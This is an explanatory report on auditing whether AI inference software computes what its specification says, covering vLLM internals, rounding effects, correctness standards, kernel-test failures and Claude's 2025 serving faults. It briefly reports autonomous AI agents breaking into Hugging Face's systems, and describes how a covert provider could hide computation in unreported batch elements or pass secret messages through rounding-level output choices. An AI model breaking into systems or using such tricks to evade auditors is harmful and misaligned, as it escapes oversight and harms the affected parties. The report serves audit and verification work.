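# Verifying that AI inference software is correct when only part of it can be seen

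## The software that serves an AI model, and what an auditor can see of it

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to get an answer from it. For a large language model the answer is text, and a good deal of machinery lies between a user's request and that text: web servers, a program that cuts text into numbered pieces, a scheduler, the model's own code, libraries of matrix arithmetic, a compiler, a driver and a chip. All of it together is the inference stack. The party that runs the stack is the provider, and an auditor is any outside party that wants assurance about it, from a paying customer to a government inspector. (Some papers call these two the prover and the verifier.)

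Verification here means checking only that the stack computed what its specification calls for. The specification states which model weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model) should run, at what numerical precision, and with what rule for choosing words. A stack can meet its specification exactly and still return a false or dangerous answer because of a fault in the model, which is a separate problem. Even this limited check is hard, since hardly any auditor sees the whole stack. An auditor's view is what that auditor can observe, and a closed component is a part whose source code or design the auditor cannot read.

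### The path of one request

vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, makes a convenient example because anyone can read its code. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traces a request through the version of August 2025, and vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes the same arrangement of processes: an API server facing the web, an engine core that plans the work, and one worker process for each GPU, the accelerator chip that does the arithmetic.

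When a request arrives, the API server first turns its text into numbers. In a chat, a short script called the chat template joins the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns and the new message into one long string, with markers that show who is speaking. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Mistakes in these steps can do great damage. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running on vLLM. The test counted successful tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside program. Moonshot's own service made close to 1,300 on the benchmark, while the vLLM set-up made 218. The main cause was a template setting that vLLM dropped without warning. As a result, the prompt ended after the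 user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. The template also turned an empty message into stray characters in the prompt, and an over-strict parser rejected usable calls. Fixing these faults, none of which involved the matrix arithmetic, brought the count to about a thousand.

A busy provider runs several copies of the engine, so after the prompt is converted to tokens, the API server routes it to one of them. vLLM scores each copy by multiplying its number of waiting requests by four and adding its number of running requests, then sends the new request to the copy with the lowest score. The user does not learn which copy or machine handled the request.

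Next, the scheduler groups requests into batches, because a GPU is most efficient when it serves many at once. The batch size is the number of requests that go through the model together in one pass. vLLM regroups requests at every step, a practice called continuous batching, so a request may share its first pass with three others and its next with forty.

The model processes the whole prompt and produces the first new token in a stage called prefill, then produces one more token per pass in a stage called decode. To avoid repeating work, the engine stores each token's key and value vectors from every attention layer in the key-value cache. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens and reuses old blocks when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. Part of the computation behind a reply may therefore have happened during someone else's earlier request.

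Each pass ends in logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*),

and its log-probability is the logarithm of *p<sub>i</sub>*. The engine then samples, which means that it draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, often after discarding the least likely ones. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. The same seed with the same probabilities, and the same sampling code, gives the same draw. The engine appends the token and repeats the cycle until it meets a stop condition, then turns the tokens back into text.

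Providers speed up this loop with shortcuts such as speculative decoding, in which a small, fast draft method proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The engine keeps a proposed token if the large model gives it at least as much probability as the draft method did. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability *p*<sub>large</sub>/*p*<sub>draft</sub>, and at the first rejection it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. Done correctly, this leaves the output distribution unchanged. An engine that skipped the check would run even faster and produce text that looked much the same.

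Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, say 4 or 8 instead of 16, which saves memory and time but makes the model somewhat less accurate. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 929 reported faults, places this step in a conversion phase before serving begins. vLLM quantizes the weights while loading them so that, according to its documentation, each GPU loads only its own share. A model of 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, but each of 16 GPUs should have to load only 50. The weights in the chip's memory may therefore match no published file, so an auditor cannot tell from a checksum of the file what ran.

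### Below the engine

vLLM's model code says, in effect, "multiply these two matrices". A kernel does the multiplying: a small program that carries out one operation on the accelerator. Some kernels are open, including those of FlashAttention, a widely used library for the attention step. Many of the matrix multiplications go to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's proprietary maths library, which holds a large stock of kernels and dispatches one or another according to the shape of the matrices. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, looked for a pattern in that choice, found no obvious one, and resorted to a catalogue of which shape leads to which kernel.

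Even an open kernel passes through a compiler before it runs. NVIDIA's tools translate the programmer's code into PTX, an intermediate language common to many chips, and then into SASS, the machine code of one chip generation. The second translation is hard for an auditor to follow. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) notes that the compiler may reorder instructions during this step, and that NVIDIA offers no official assembler for writing SASS directly. Some of the compiling can also happen on the provider's machine just before execution. The compiler's changes can affect results. Cankaya found it merging a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once where the source code implies two roundings.

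The driver sits between these programs and the chip. NVIDIA has open-sourced only part of it, the modules that run inside the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, unrelated to the kernels above). According to NVIDIA's announcement, the open modules work with the same firmware and user-mode software as before, including CUDA, and TechSpot reports that the user-space components remain closed.

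The chip is the lowest layer. It has dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, which add numbers in an order the manufacturer fixes in the hardware, and others for functions such as exponentials and square roots. The circuits for these functions do not always return the correctly rounded answer. Cankaya measured deviations of up to two units in the last digit, and *SFU-Sim* (2026) is a project to reconstruct the circuits' behaviour bit by bit from outside.

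This description covers only one manufacturer's hardware. PyTorch's *vLLM* page also lists AMD GPUs, Google TPUs, AWS Trainium and Intel CPUs, and the layers below the engine differ on each.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractional numbers with a limited count of digits, and they round after each step. bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can therefore represent only every second whole number: 256, 258, 260 and so on. The number 257 falls exactly halfway between two of these, and the standard rule for ties sends it down to 256. So, if every intermediate result has to fit into bf16:

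- (256 + 1) + 1: the first sum rounds back to 256, and so does the second. The result is 256.
- 256 + (1 + 1): the bracket gives 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258. The result is 258.

Both answers follow the rules of the format, so neither comes from a bug. Under those rules the brackets can change the result, although they would not in school arithmetic.

In practice, GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format and round to bf16 when they store the result. This reduces the effect but does not remove it; the same example works in 32 bits with 16,777,216 in place of 256. Each entry in a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and different kernels group those terms differently. Changing the batch size alone can cause a different kernel to run, which can change the last digit of the result. Small differences like this that occur without a fault are benign numerical noise.

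Numerical noise can change the text a model produces. Suppose the seed produces a draw of 0.6000, and the engine picks the first candidate token whenever the draw is below that token's probability. If one run computes the probability as 0.6001 and another as 0.5999, the two runs pick different tokens, and each continues from different text. An auditor who gets two different replies to the same prompt therefore cannot conclude from that alone that something is wrong.

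### What an auditor can observe

The table sets out the main views, from least to most.

| View | What the auditor holds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts, replies and the advertised name of the model | Everything behind the endpoint |
| Log-probabilities and control of the seed | Also the probabilities of likely tokens, and a repeatable random draw | Weights, precision, hidden prompts, batch, all code |
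| Declared configuration and logs | The provider's statement of what ran, with records of requests | Whether the statement is true |
| Compressed internal activations | A hash or short numerical summary of values from inside the model | The full values, and the code behind them |
| The provider's source code | Engine, templates, model code, custom kernels | Whether this is the code that runs |
| Binaries and on-site access | The compiled programs and the machines themselves | What the vendors' source code and designs would explain |
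| Usually hidden under every view | None of the following: source of the vendor's maths library and compiler, user-space driver and firmware, chip design | How these parts work inside, though outsiders can test how they behave |

Each row's access does not necessarily include the access in the rows before it. A customer who runs an open model on rented machines can read all of vLLM's code without having any logs from anyone else's service. An inspector may get logs but no code.

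The value of a declared configuration depends on what it includes. Cankaya lists what is needed to reproduce the numbers inside the model: the chip type, the exact weights as deployed, how the provider splits the model across chips, the software versions with any custom kernels, and the batch size at each pass. Cankaya deliberately leaves out sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, adds the tokenizer revision and the decoding policy (the rule for picking tokens). Going by the Kimi K2 episode, the chat template belongs there too.

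Compressed activations are a compromise between showing an auditor the inside of the model and showing nothing. Activations are the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, and they are far too large to store for every request. A cryptographic hash of one tensor (an array of these values) from late in the computation is tiny and depends on nearly everything computed before it, but comparing two hashes shows only whether they match. A numerical summary, such as a projection onto a few dimensions, also shows how far apart two runs are. Ordinary interfaces offer neither. According to Cankaya, vLLM's public interface exposes log-probabilities but nothing from deeper inside the model.

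An auditor who has the binaries can analyse them usefully, but the work is slow and specialised. *CuLifter* (2026), a tool that translates GPU machine code back into a more readable form, has to reconstruct data types and control structure that compilation discarded. Outsiders have even had to work out how the instructions are encoded. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* (2026) infers the encoding for NVIDIA's Rubin chips from 14,970 compiled files containing about 72 million instructions.

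Writers on AI audits usually sort access into black-, grey- and white-box, but they disagree about what counts as grey-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes log-probabilities and some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs, prompts and configuration but not the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places source code outside all three categories and calls it "outside-the-box". A more serious problem for verifying inference is that all three papers centre white-box access on the model's weights, activations or training data, so an auditor could have every weight and still know nothing about how the matrix library adds numbers.

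### Why the view stays partial, and who wants more

For the layers from the vendor's library down, the provider cannot give an auditor the source code of cuBLAS or the circuit plans of a GPU, because it normally does not have them.

In the higher layers of the software, the provider has the material but withholds it, usually citing trade secrets. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition is making companies less open about their data and architectures. Some of this caution is justified. Researchers have used returned log-probabilities to work out a model's internal dimensions, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that plain API access has been enough to extract training data and to distil a model into a cheaper copy. Weights are also worth stealing, so each additional person or machine that can read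 them adds a security risk. Privacy is another obstacle, because logs contain users' prompts, and a batch mixes requests from many users, so a full record of the forward pass for one person's request exposes the others.

Working on site does not remove these limits. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. They were investigating the agents' conduct, not the correctness of inference, but an auditor of inference software could hardly count on better terms.

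Several groups want assurance about the AI models being served. Customers want the model they pay for. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, need to know that the public is using the model they tested, because their results would otherwise no longer apply. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, singles out proof of which model version is running as both technically tractable and commercially useful. Regulators want to check compliance. Cankaya considers the harder case of rival states that have agreed to restrain AI development but do not trust each other. Providers would also benefit, because the same tools would reveal tampering by an insider.

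### Honest faults and false reports

These auditors face two different kinds of provider. One is honest but has bugs. Moonshot ran into this after releasing Kimi's weights for anyone to host. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many complaints about poor benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. It also reports a starker gap, on one evaluation, between Moonshot's own service and other companies'. Moonshot tested further and found that such differences were widespread. Moonshot benefits if its own service looks best, and the post doesn't say how many hosts were affected, but the vLLM episode independently shows how such a gap can arise unintentionally. The customer sees only that the model performs badly, and can't tell whether the fault is in the model or the software serving it.

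The other kind of provider may misreport. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money behind an API: using a smaller model under load, cutting weights to 4 bits, skipping layers, shortening the context, doing less hidden reasoning than advertised, returning draft tokens that the large model never checked, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. The list covers what a provider could gain by doing and does not record any provider caught doing it. Cankaya describes a covert adversary, who complies only where detection is likely and has aims beyond saving money. Such a provider could hide extra computation in unreported batch elements, or send secret messages through its choice among outputs whose differences could be attributed to rounding noise.

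The outputs alone may not distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate misreporting. A provider who serves 4-bit weights because of a configuration error can return exactly the same text as one who does it to save money. The two cases differ in what other evidence an auditor can rely on. An honest provider's logs can contain errors, but they aren't designed to mislead, and a fault doesn't depend on whether a prompt is a test. When a provider may misreport, the auditor has to check each line of the declared configuration, and test traffic has to look like ordinary traffic so that the provider can't treat it differently.

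A customer of a closed model would need the weights, the full prompt including its hidden parts, and the seed to run a request again and compare the results. Song observes that such a customer never has them. A signed receipt from the provider does not help much, because the provider is the party under suspicion.

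## What it means for inference to be correct

An auditor who reruns a request still needs a rule for deciding whether the two results agree. Rounding can make two faultless runs produce different text, and a faulty run can produce the same text as a faultless one. Engineers and researchers use "correct" for at least five rules, and an inference stack can satisfy some while breaking others.

### Five standards

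- Formula agreement: if exact arithmetic on real numbers replaced every rounded operation in the program, the program would compute the specified function for every permitted input.
- Tolerance agreement: each computed value *o* lies close to a reference value *r*, so that |*o* − *r*| ≤ *atol* + *rtol* × |*r*|. Here *atol* is a fixed allowance and *rtol* an allowance in proportion to the reference.
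- Bitwise agreement: the stack returns exactly the bits that a declared configuration (these weights, this precision, these kernels, this chip, this batch size) returns for the same request.
- Distribution agreement: for every prompt, each possible reply is as probable under the stack as under the specification.
- Behavioural agreement: the stack gets the same average scores as the reference on a chosen set of tests, within a stated margin.

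In practice, engineers mix these definitions. vLLM's guide for contributors describes two tests for a newly added language model. The strict test requires the text to exactly match that of Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used open library. The looser test compares log-probabilities. Both tests are optional, and both use Transformers' output as the correct answer.

### One softmax under all five

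Suppose a model has only three tokens in its vocabulary, A, B and C, with logits of 2.000, 2.005 and 0. The declared configuration keeps the logits in 32-bit precision and applies the softmax, the probability formula given earlier, at temperature 1. An altered version rounds the logits to bf16 before applying the same softmax. Between 2 and 4, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/64, so 2.005 becomes 2.

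| Token | Declared logit | Declared probability | Altered logit | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.000 | 0.4672 | 2.000 | 0.4683 |
| B | 2.005 | 0.4696 | 2.000 | 0.4683 |
| C | 0 | 0.0632 | 0 | 0.0634 |

The verdicts on the altered version differ:

| Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Formula | Pass: without rounding, the two programs are the same |
| Tolerance | Pass with *atol* = *rtol* = 10<sup>-2</sup>, fail with 10<sup>-4</sup> |
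| Bitwise | Fail |
| Distribution | Fail, by a hair at temperature 1 and completely at temperature 0 |
| Behavioural | Depends on what A and B mean |

At temperature 1, B's probability shifts the most, by about 0.0012. An auditor who could only sample tokens would need more than half a million samples before a shift that small exceeded two standard errors. At temperature 0, the engine always takes the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding), so the declared version returns B every time. The altered version has a tie for the highest logit, and if its code breaks ties in favour of the earlier token, it returns A every time. A maths test would probably score both runs the same if A and B are "so" and "thus", but one run would get the question wrong if they are "7" and "8".

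The result of the bitwise check also depends on what the provider declared. If the provider had declared bf16 logits, the altered version would pass and the 32-bit version would fail, even though it is closer to the true values.

### Which standards imply which

Bitwise agreement is the strongest of the five relative to its own reference. If it holds for every request and covers sampling as well as the logits, the output distribution matches the declared configuration's, and so do the expected scores on any test that depends only on the replies. But it doesn't show that the stack computes the formula correctly, because the declared configuration can contain a bug, which the stack would reproduce exactly.

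None of these implications holds in reverse. Speculative decoding does different arithmetic but in theory keeps the same distribution, up to the precision limits of the hardware, according to vLLM's *Speculative Decoding*. Two systems can also get equal scores while giving very different replies.

Software can implement the right formula and still fail a tolerance test because its rounding errors are too large. It can also pass the test with the wrong formula, since the test covers only the inputs tried and a loose tolerance can hide a wrong answer.

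A tolerance on the logits gives some control over the distribution. If every logit is within ε of its reference value, each exponential in the softmax changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/*T*), up or down, and so does their sum. The probability of any token therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2ε/*T*). In the example ε is 0.005, so the bound is about 1 per cent, and the actual change is under 0.3 per cent. The guarantee weakens quickly over a long reply because the factors multiply. With ε at 0.001 and *T* at 1, the bound for a reply of a thousand tokens is a factor of about 7.4. The guarantee also becomes useless as the temperature approaches zero. For greedy decoding, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the condition that the top token cannot change as long as its lead over the runner-up is more than 2ε.

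### Where tolerance tests go wrong

Everyday kernel testing relies mostly on the tolerance check, which researchers have recently examined closely because AI systems now write many kernels. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) audits KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks in which a model writes GPU code and a test suite compares the results with PyTorch's.

The test for the softmax task accepts kernels that are wrong by any sensible reading of the task. It applies the softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each exponential is at least 1, so the sum is at least 393,216, and no output can exceed *e*/393,216, or about 7 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. The check allows an absolute error of 10<sup>-4</sup>, so a kernel that writes zeros everywhere passes. Three other faulty kernels also passed: one that skipped half the output positions, one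 that stored every value one place too far to the right, and one from which Martínez and Sorensen had removed a synchronisation barrier. On a smaller matrix, the kernels that skipped or misplaced values were off by 6.5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> or more, which is large enough to detect.

The same audit found the opposite failure. Martínez and Sorensen also write kernels in Kuiper, a language in which a machine-checked proof accompanies the code. One kernel computed a matrix-vector product with about a million terms per sum, using the textbook method of adding from left to right. Its proof was sound, but it failed KernelBench's check, differing from PyTorch's result by as much as 53.5. PyTorch adds the terms in another, unspecified order, and Martínez and Sorensen note that it isn't clear in advance which result is more accurate. When they switched to Kahan summation, which carries a running correction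 for lost digits, the maximum difference fell to roughly 0.03. The proved statement didn't change, because Kuiper's proofs about sums leave out rounding and give no error bound. The first version therefore had formula agreement without tolerance agreement, and a user would have had reason to complain despite the proof.

Martínez and Sorensen report a third case that is harder to judge. Five generated matrix multiplications, which had no proofs, failed at a tolerance of 10<sup>-4</sup> and passed at 10<sup>-3</sup>. They were written in Triton, a language that by default rounds 32-bit inputs to a shorter format called TF32 before multiplying. All five passed with full precision switched on. Martínez and Sorensen call the two behaviours equally defensible. That holds if nobody has specified the precision, but TF32 is a fault if the specification says 32-bit multiplication.

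In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) injected faults on purpose to estimate how many such checks miss overall. They made 10,303 small changes to working kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and kept the 7,384 for which they could find at least one valid input that exposed the fault. At a tolerance of 10<sup>-2</sup>, the official test missed 16.9 per cent of them. It missed only 8.7 per cent of plain arithmetic errors, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, but 78.6 per cent of precision faults, such as a running total kept in too few bits. These percentages depend on the choice of faults, which the study generated by fixed rules. Still, the higher miss rate for precision faults makes sense, because a tolerance allows small numerical differences whether or not they were avoidable.

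*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) proposes an obvious remedy, random tests with harsher inputs, and reports that its checker caught all 9 buggy kernels in a set of 24 and passed all 15 correct ones. But when Du, Luu and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on their larger collection, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Correct kernels can fail such tests because very large inputs of mixed sign cancel in a sum, which leaves a small result with a large rounding error.

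Production software has the same problem. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, describes a vLLM kernel for Mamba2, a type of model that carries a running state through the text. A wrong memory offset corrupted the output for some sequences when vLLM processed several together. For most settings, the test set both tolerances in the formula to 0.5, and it checked only one output channel. After the fix, the tolerances dropped to between 0.005 and 0.01, but a second bug on the same code path survived until a later release. Shi also examined the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

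### Approximations and bad references

Some parts of a stack are approximate by design, so they fail the formula standard even when they work as intended. For example, an engine may use a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens, called an approximate top-k search, and then sample among those it finds. If the search missed B in the three-token example, A's probability would jump from 0.47 to 0.88, though the reply might still read well. In 2025, a fault in an approximate top-k search reached users of Anthropic's Claude, in connection with a compiler flag that affected precision. To call the result of such a search wrong, an auditor needs a specification that includes the approximation and limits the error it may introduce.

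Shi offers a way to specify part of this by giving each kernel a reference program in exact arithmetic and a precision plan. The plan fixes the number format of each stored value and the accuracy of each library function, but allows additions in any order. Any implementation that follows the plan counts as correct. Rounding that the plan doesn't include counts as a fault, so the altered softmax above would fail unless the plan listed its bf16 step.

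From the plan, Shi's tool works out a separate allowance for each output and input. For a sum of *n* products, a classical bound on the rounding error is

|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ *nu*/(1 − *nu*) × Σ|*x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>*|,

where *ŝ* is the computed sum, *s* the exact one, and *u* the largest relative error of a single rounding. The right-hand side grows with the size of the terms, while the result may be close to zero if they cancel. A tolerance in proportion to the result is then too strict for some inputs and too loose for others. On one normalisation kernel, correct implementations needed an allowance of 0.00625 for ordinary inputs and 0.125 for rows of nearly vanishing values. The tool uses a tighter bound by default, based on the assumption that rounding errors average out to zero. It caught 116 of 124 injected faults on one GPU, against 59 to 83 for fixed tolerances, and raised no false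 alarm in 33,960 runs of correct code. That is strong evidence for the approach, though it comes from the tool's own author and covers three libraries and two GPU generations, and the guarantee still rests on assumptions about the hardware that tests can support but not prove.

All of this requires a trustworthy reference. Shi describes a training kernel that returned 0.00146484 when the true value was about 0.00146491. The reference, PyTorch's bf16 version, returned 0.0018158, which was 24 per cent off. PyTorch's standard comparison flagged the kernel, although the kernel was more accurate than the reference. Du, Luu and colleagues found two KernelBench problems where the official 32-bit reference differs from the same program run in 64 bits by more than the benchmark's tolerance, in one case by as much as 0.74. No 32-bit implementation can be meaningfully tested on those two problems.

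Developers sometimes prefer the less accurate answer. One kernel in Liger-Kernel, an open-source library, was more accurate than Hugging Face's version because it skipped a rounding step. The maintainers added the rounding so that the outputs would match. Both choices are reasonable, but each is correct under a different specification, so readers of a bug report can't tell which output is wrong unless the report names the specification.

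Testers can try to avoid tolerances by looking for behavior that would be wrong at any tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) lists several examples, including a crash, an ordinary number where the reference gives NaN (the marker for an undefined result), and a different answer on each run. The last is debatable because some legitimate GPU kernels add terms in whatever order the threads finish, so the last digits of their results vary. This variation is a fault only if the specification requires repeatable results.

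### How much precision changes the answers

Small numerical differences matter little unless they change the reply. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often they do in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five maths and coding benchmarks, using greedy decoding. They used 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, and ran each one in bf16, in fp16 (a 16-bit format with three more significant binary digits than bf16) and in 32 bits. Within each format, only the set-up changed, so an idealised machine would have given the same replies in all 12.

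The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. With a single greedy run per set-up on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 maths contest, its accuracy had a standard deviation across set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in bf16, 5.74 in fp16 and zero in 32 bits. The bf16 figure, widely quoted as 9 per cent, equals just under three problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set of maths problems, the spread was about one point in either 16-bit format. Individual replies varied far more than the scores. In bf16, replies diverged on over 90 per cent of the MATH500 problems, against 2.2 per cent in 32 bits. With random sampling and 64 runs per AIME problem, the spread between set-ups stayed below one point for every model, and for the DeepSeek model it was larger in 32 bits than in bf16, apparently by chance.

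Du, Khan and colleagues have since compared bf16 directly with fp16 on the same GPU. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts gave different text, depending on the model and benchmark. They traced the differences to near-ties between the leading tokens. In one set of 59 diverging replies from a small model, the top two tokens had exactly equal bf16 logits at the measured step in 30 cases, as A and B do in the altered softmax. The rounding error accumulated in earlier layers was about as large in replies that agreed as in replies that didn't.

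The same model run in two number formats can get similar average scores but differ on many individual problems. On 100 school maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 27 right in bf16 and 28 in fp16, yet 19 problems changed between right and wrong. That rate doesn't hold generally. The Qwen test used bare prompts and accuracy was low, whereas a Llama model with its proper chat template and 66 per cent accuracy flipped on only 2 per cent of problems. Outputs can also differ in wording without changing the result. On a programming benchmark, the Qwen model's two versions passed or failed together on 97.6 per cent of problems, though their text matched on only 26.2 per cent.

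Cutting the weights to 8 bits can change average scores just as little. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a developer's report, compares 8-bit and bf16 versions of one model on 32 benchmarks and finds a mean difference of 0.0006 on accuracy scores between 0 and 1, with 17 small gains and 15 small losses. The developers left out another benchmark because the two versions returned empty replies at different rates, 11.7 per cent against 10.3. A customer who had paid for bf16 could learn little from the average about which version was running. Two serving programs run honestly with the same weights and precision still produce somewhat different outputs. The paper on DiFR, a statistical method for auditing inference, measures this difference.

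### Identity, integrity and quality

Three other properties are often mistaken for correctness. The first is identity, which concerns which model ran. Running the weights named in the specification is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. In the Kimi K2 episode, vLLM served the genuine model but lost most of its tool calls because it handled the prompt incorrectly.

Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the software. vLLM's Mamba2 fault was in the project's own code, so even an untouched copy, verified by checksum, would have computed the wrong thing. An engineer who quietly patched the memory offset on a live server would have broken integrity while making the results more accurate.

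Quality is how good the answers are, and numerical faults don't always lower it. Of the 19 maths problems that Qwen got right in only one precision, 9 were right in bf16 and 10 in fp16. A score that matches last month's is evidence that the service is about as useful as before, but the provider could still have changed the precision, the kernels or even the weights.

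## Why a partial view leaves correctness open

After choosing a standard of correctness, an auditor still has to judge from a partial view whether the stack meets it. Some views don't give enough information to do this, however carefully the auditor works. A short definition identifies these views.

### When a view settles a question

Let *S* be the set of systems that the auditor can't rule out beforehand. For each system *s* in the set, let *V*(*s*) be everything the auditor would observe if *s* were the one running, and let *P*(*s*) be the property in question, which is either true or false of *s*. After observing *v*, the auditor knows only that the real system is one of those with *V*(*s*) = *v*. The view settles the property if *P* has the same value for all of them:

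for all *s* and *t* in *S*, if *V*(*s*) = *V*(*t*) = *v*, then *P*(*s*) = *P*(*t*).

To show that a view leaves correctness open, it is therefore enough to describe one correct system and one faulty system that would look the same to the auditor. The auditor can rule out some of the systems that still fit by observing more. Justified assumptions also rule out systems, making *S* smaller before the audit begins. The auditor can also ask a narrower question that has the same answer for all the remaining systems.

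It is easier to show that a system is faulty than to show that it is correct. If the specification fixes the reply to a prompt and the system returns something else, that one reply proves a fault. A thousand correct replies don't prove the system correct, because a system that fails on the next prompt could have produced them too. When the observations are partly random, as sampled text is, the auditor can usually get only the odds of a fault, because a correct system and a faulty one can produce the same text with different probabilities.

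### Two engines that differ at batch size seven

An imaginary engine, X, computes every reply correctly. A second engine, Y, does too, except when a pass holds exactly seven requests. It then gives the seventh request the sixth request's scores. An auditor with a perfect reference implementation sends 10,000 prompts to each engine on an otherwise idle machine, waiting for each reply before sending the next prompt. Every pass therefore holds only one request, so X and Y return the same 10,000 correct replies.

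| Change to the audit | Can it tell X from Y? |
|---|---|
| A million more prompts, one at a time | No |
| Logs of the batch size at every pass | No, though they show that seven never came up |
| The engine's source code, if the fault is in a closed kernel | No |
| Seven copies of one prompt, sent together | No: the sixth and seventh scores are the same anyway |
| Seven different prompts, sent together | Yes, if the scheduler puts them in one pass |

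Passing that last test would rule out Y, but not a similar engine that fails only at batch size 7 with prompts of more than 4,000 tokens. To generalize from tests, the auditor needs an assumption, for example that the kernel computes each request's scores in the same way whatever else is in the batch. If that is true, Y was never possible, and results at batch size 1 also hold at batch size 7.

The original audit does at least show that all 10,000 replies were correct, whichever engine was running, because the auditor compared each one with the reference.

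Real engines have had faults much like Y's. dparikh79's *Fix integer overflow in libtorch_stable/layernorm_kernels.cu pointer arithmetic* proposes a correction to a vLLM kernel that calculated memory positions in 32-bit arithmetic. A user had reported a failure with 129 sequences of 8,129 tokens, at 4,096 numbers per token. The total was 4,295,233,536 numbers, more than the 32-bit maximum of 4,294,967,295. With 128 sequences, the total would have fitted.

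NIST's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an overflow in another vLLM kernel that could give one user all or part of another user's result when both were in the same batch. vLLM fixed the overflow in version 0.27.0. An auditor testing an idle machine would not have seen this leak, because no other user's request would have been in the batch.

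The hidden condition can also be an earlier event. OSV (2026), another vulnerability database, describes a vLLM kernel for unpacking quantized weights that could leave part of its data unprocessed. The corresponding part of the output then kept whatever was already in GPU memory, possibly data from another user's request. A log of the affected request would not normally record those earlier contents.

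### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a provider initially missing faults in its own service. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip (AWS Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs) and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Some users began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August. It then found three separate faults that overlapped in time.

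The routing error began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, so a customer who sent 100 independent requests had a 45 per cent chance of having none misrouted. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before, so some users got a run of bad replies while others got none. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message. The share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI.

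Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on the 18th. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers. Each server may have been running exactly as configured. If so, an auditor who recomputed a reply under that server's configuration would have found nothing wrong.

The output corruption started on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. This was the easiest of the three faults for a user to recognise, because a Thai greeting in the middle of an English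 answer almost certainly means that something went wrong, though it doesn't show what.

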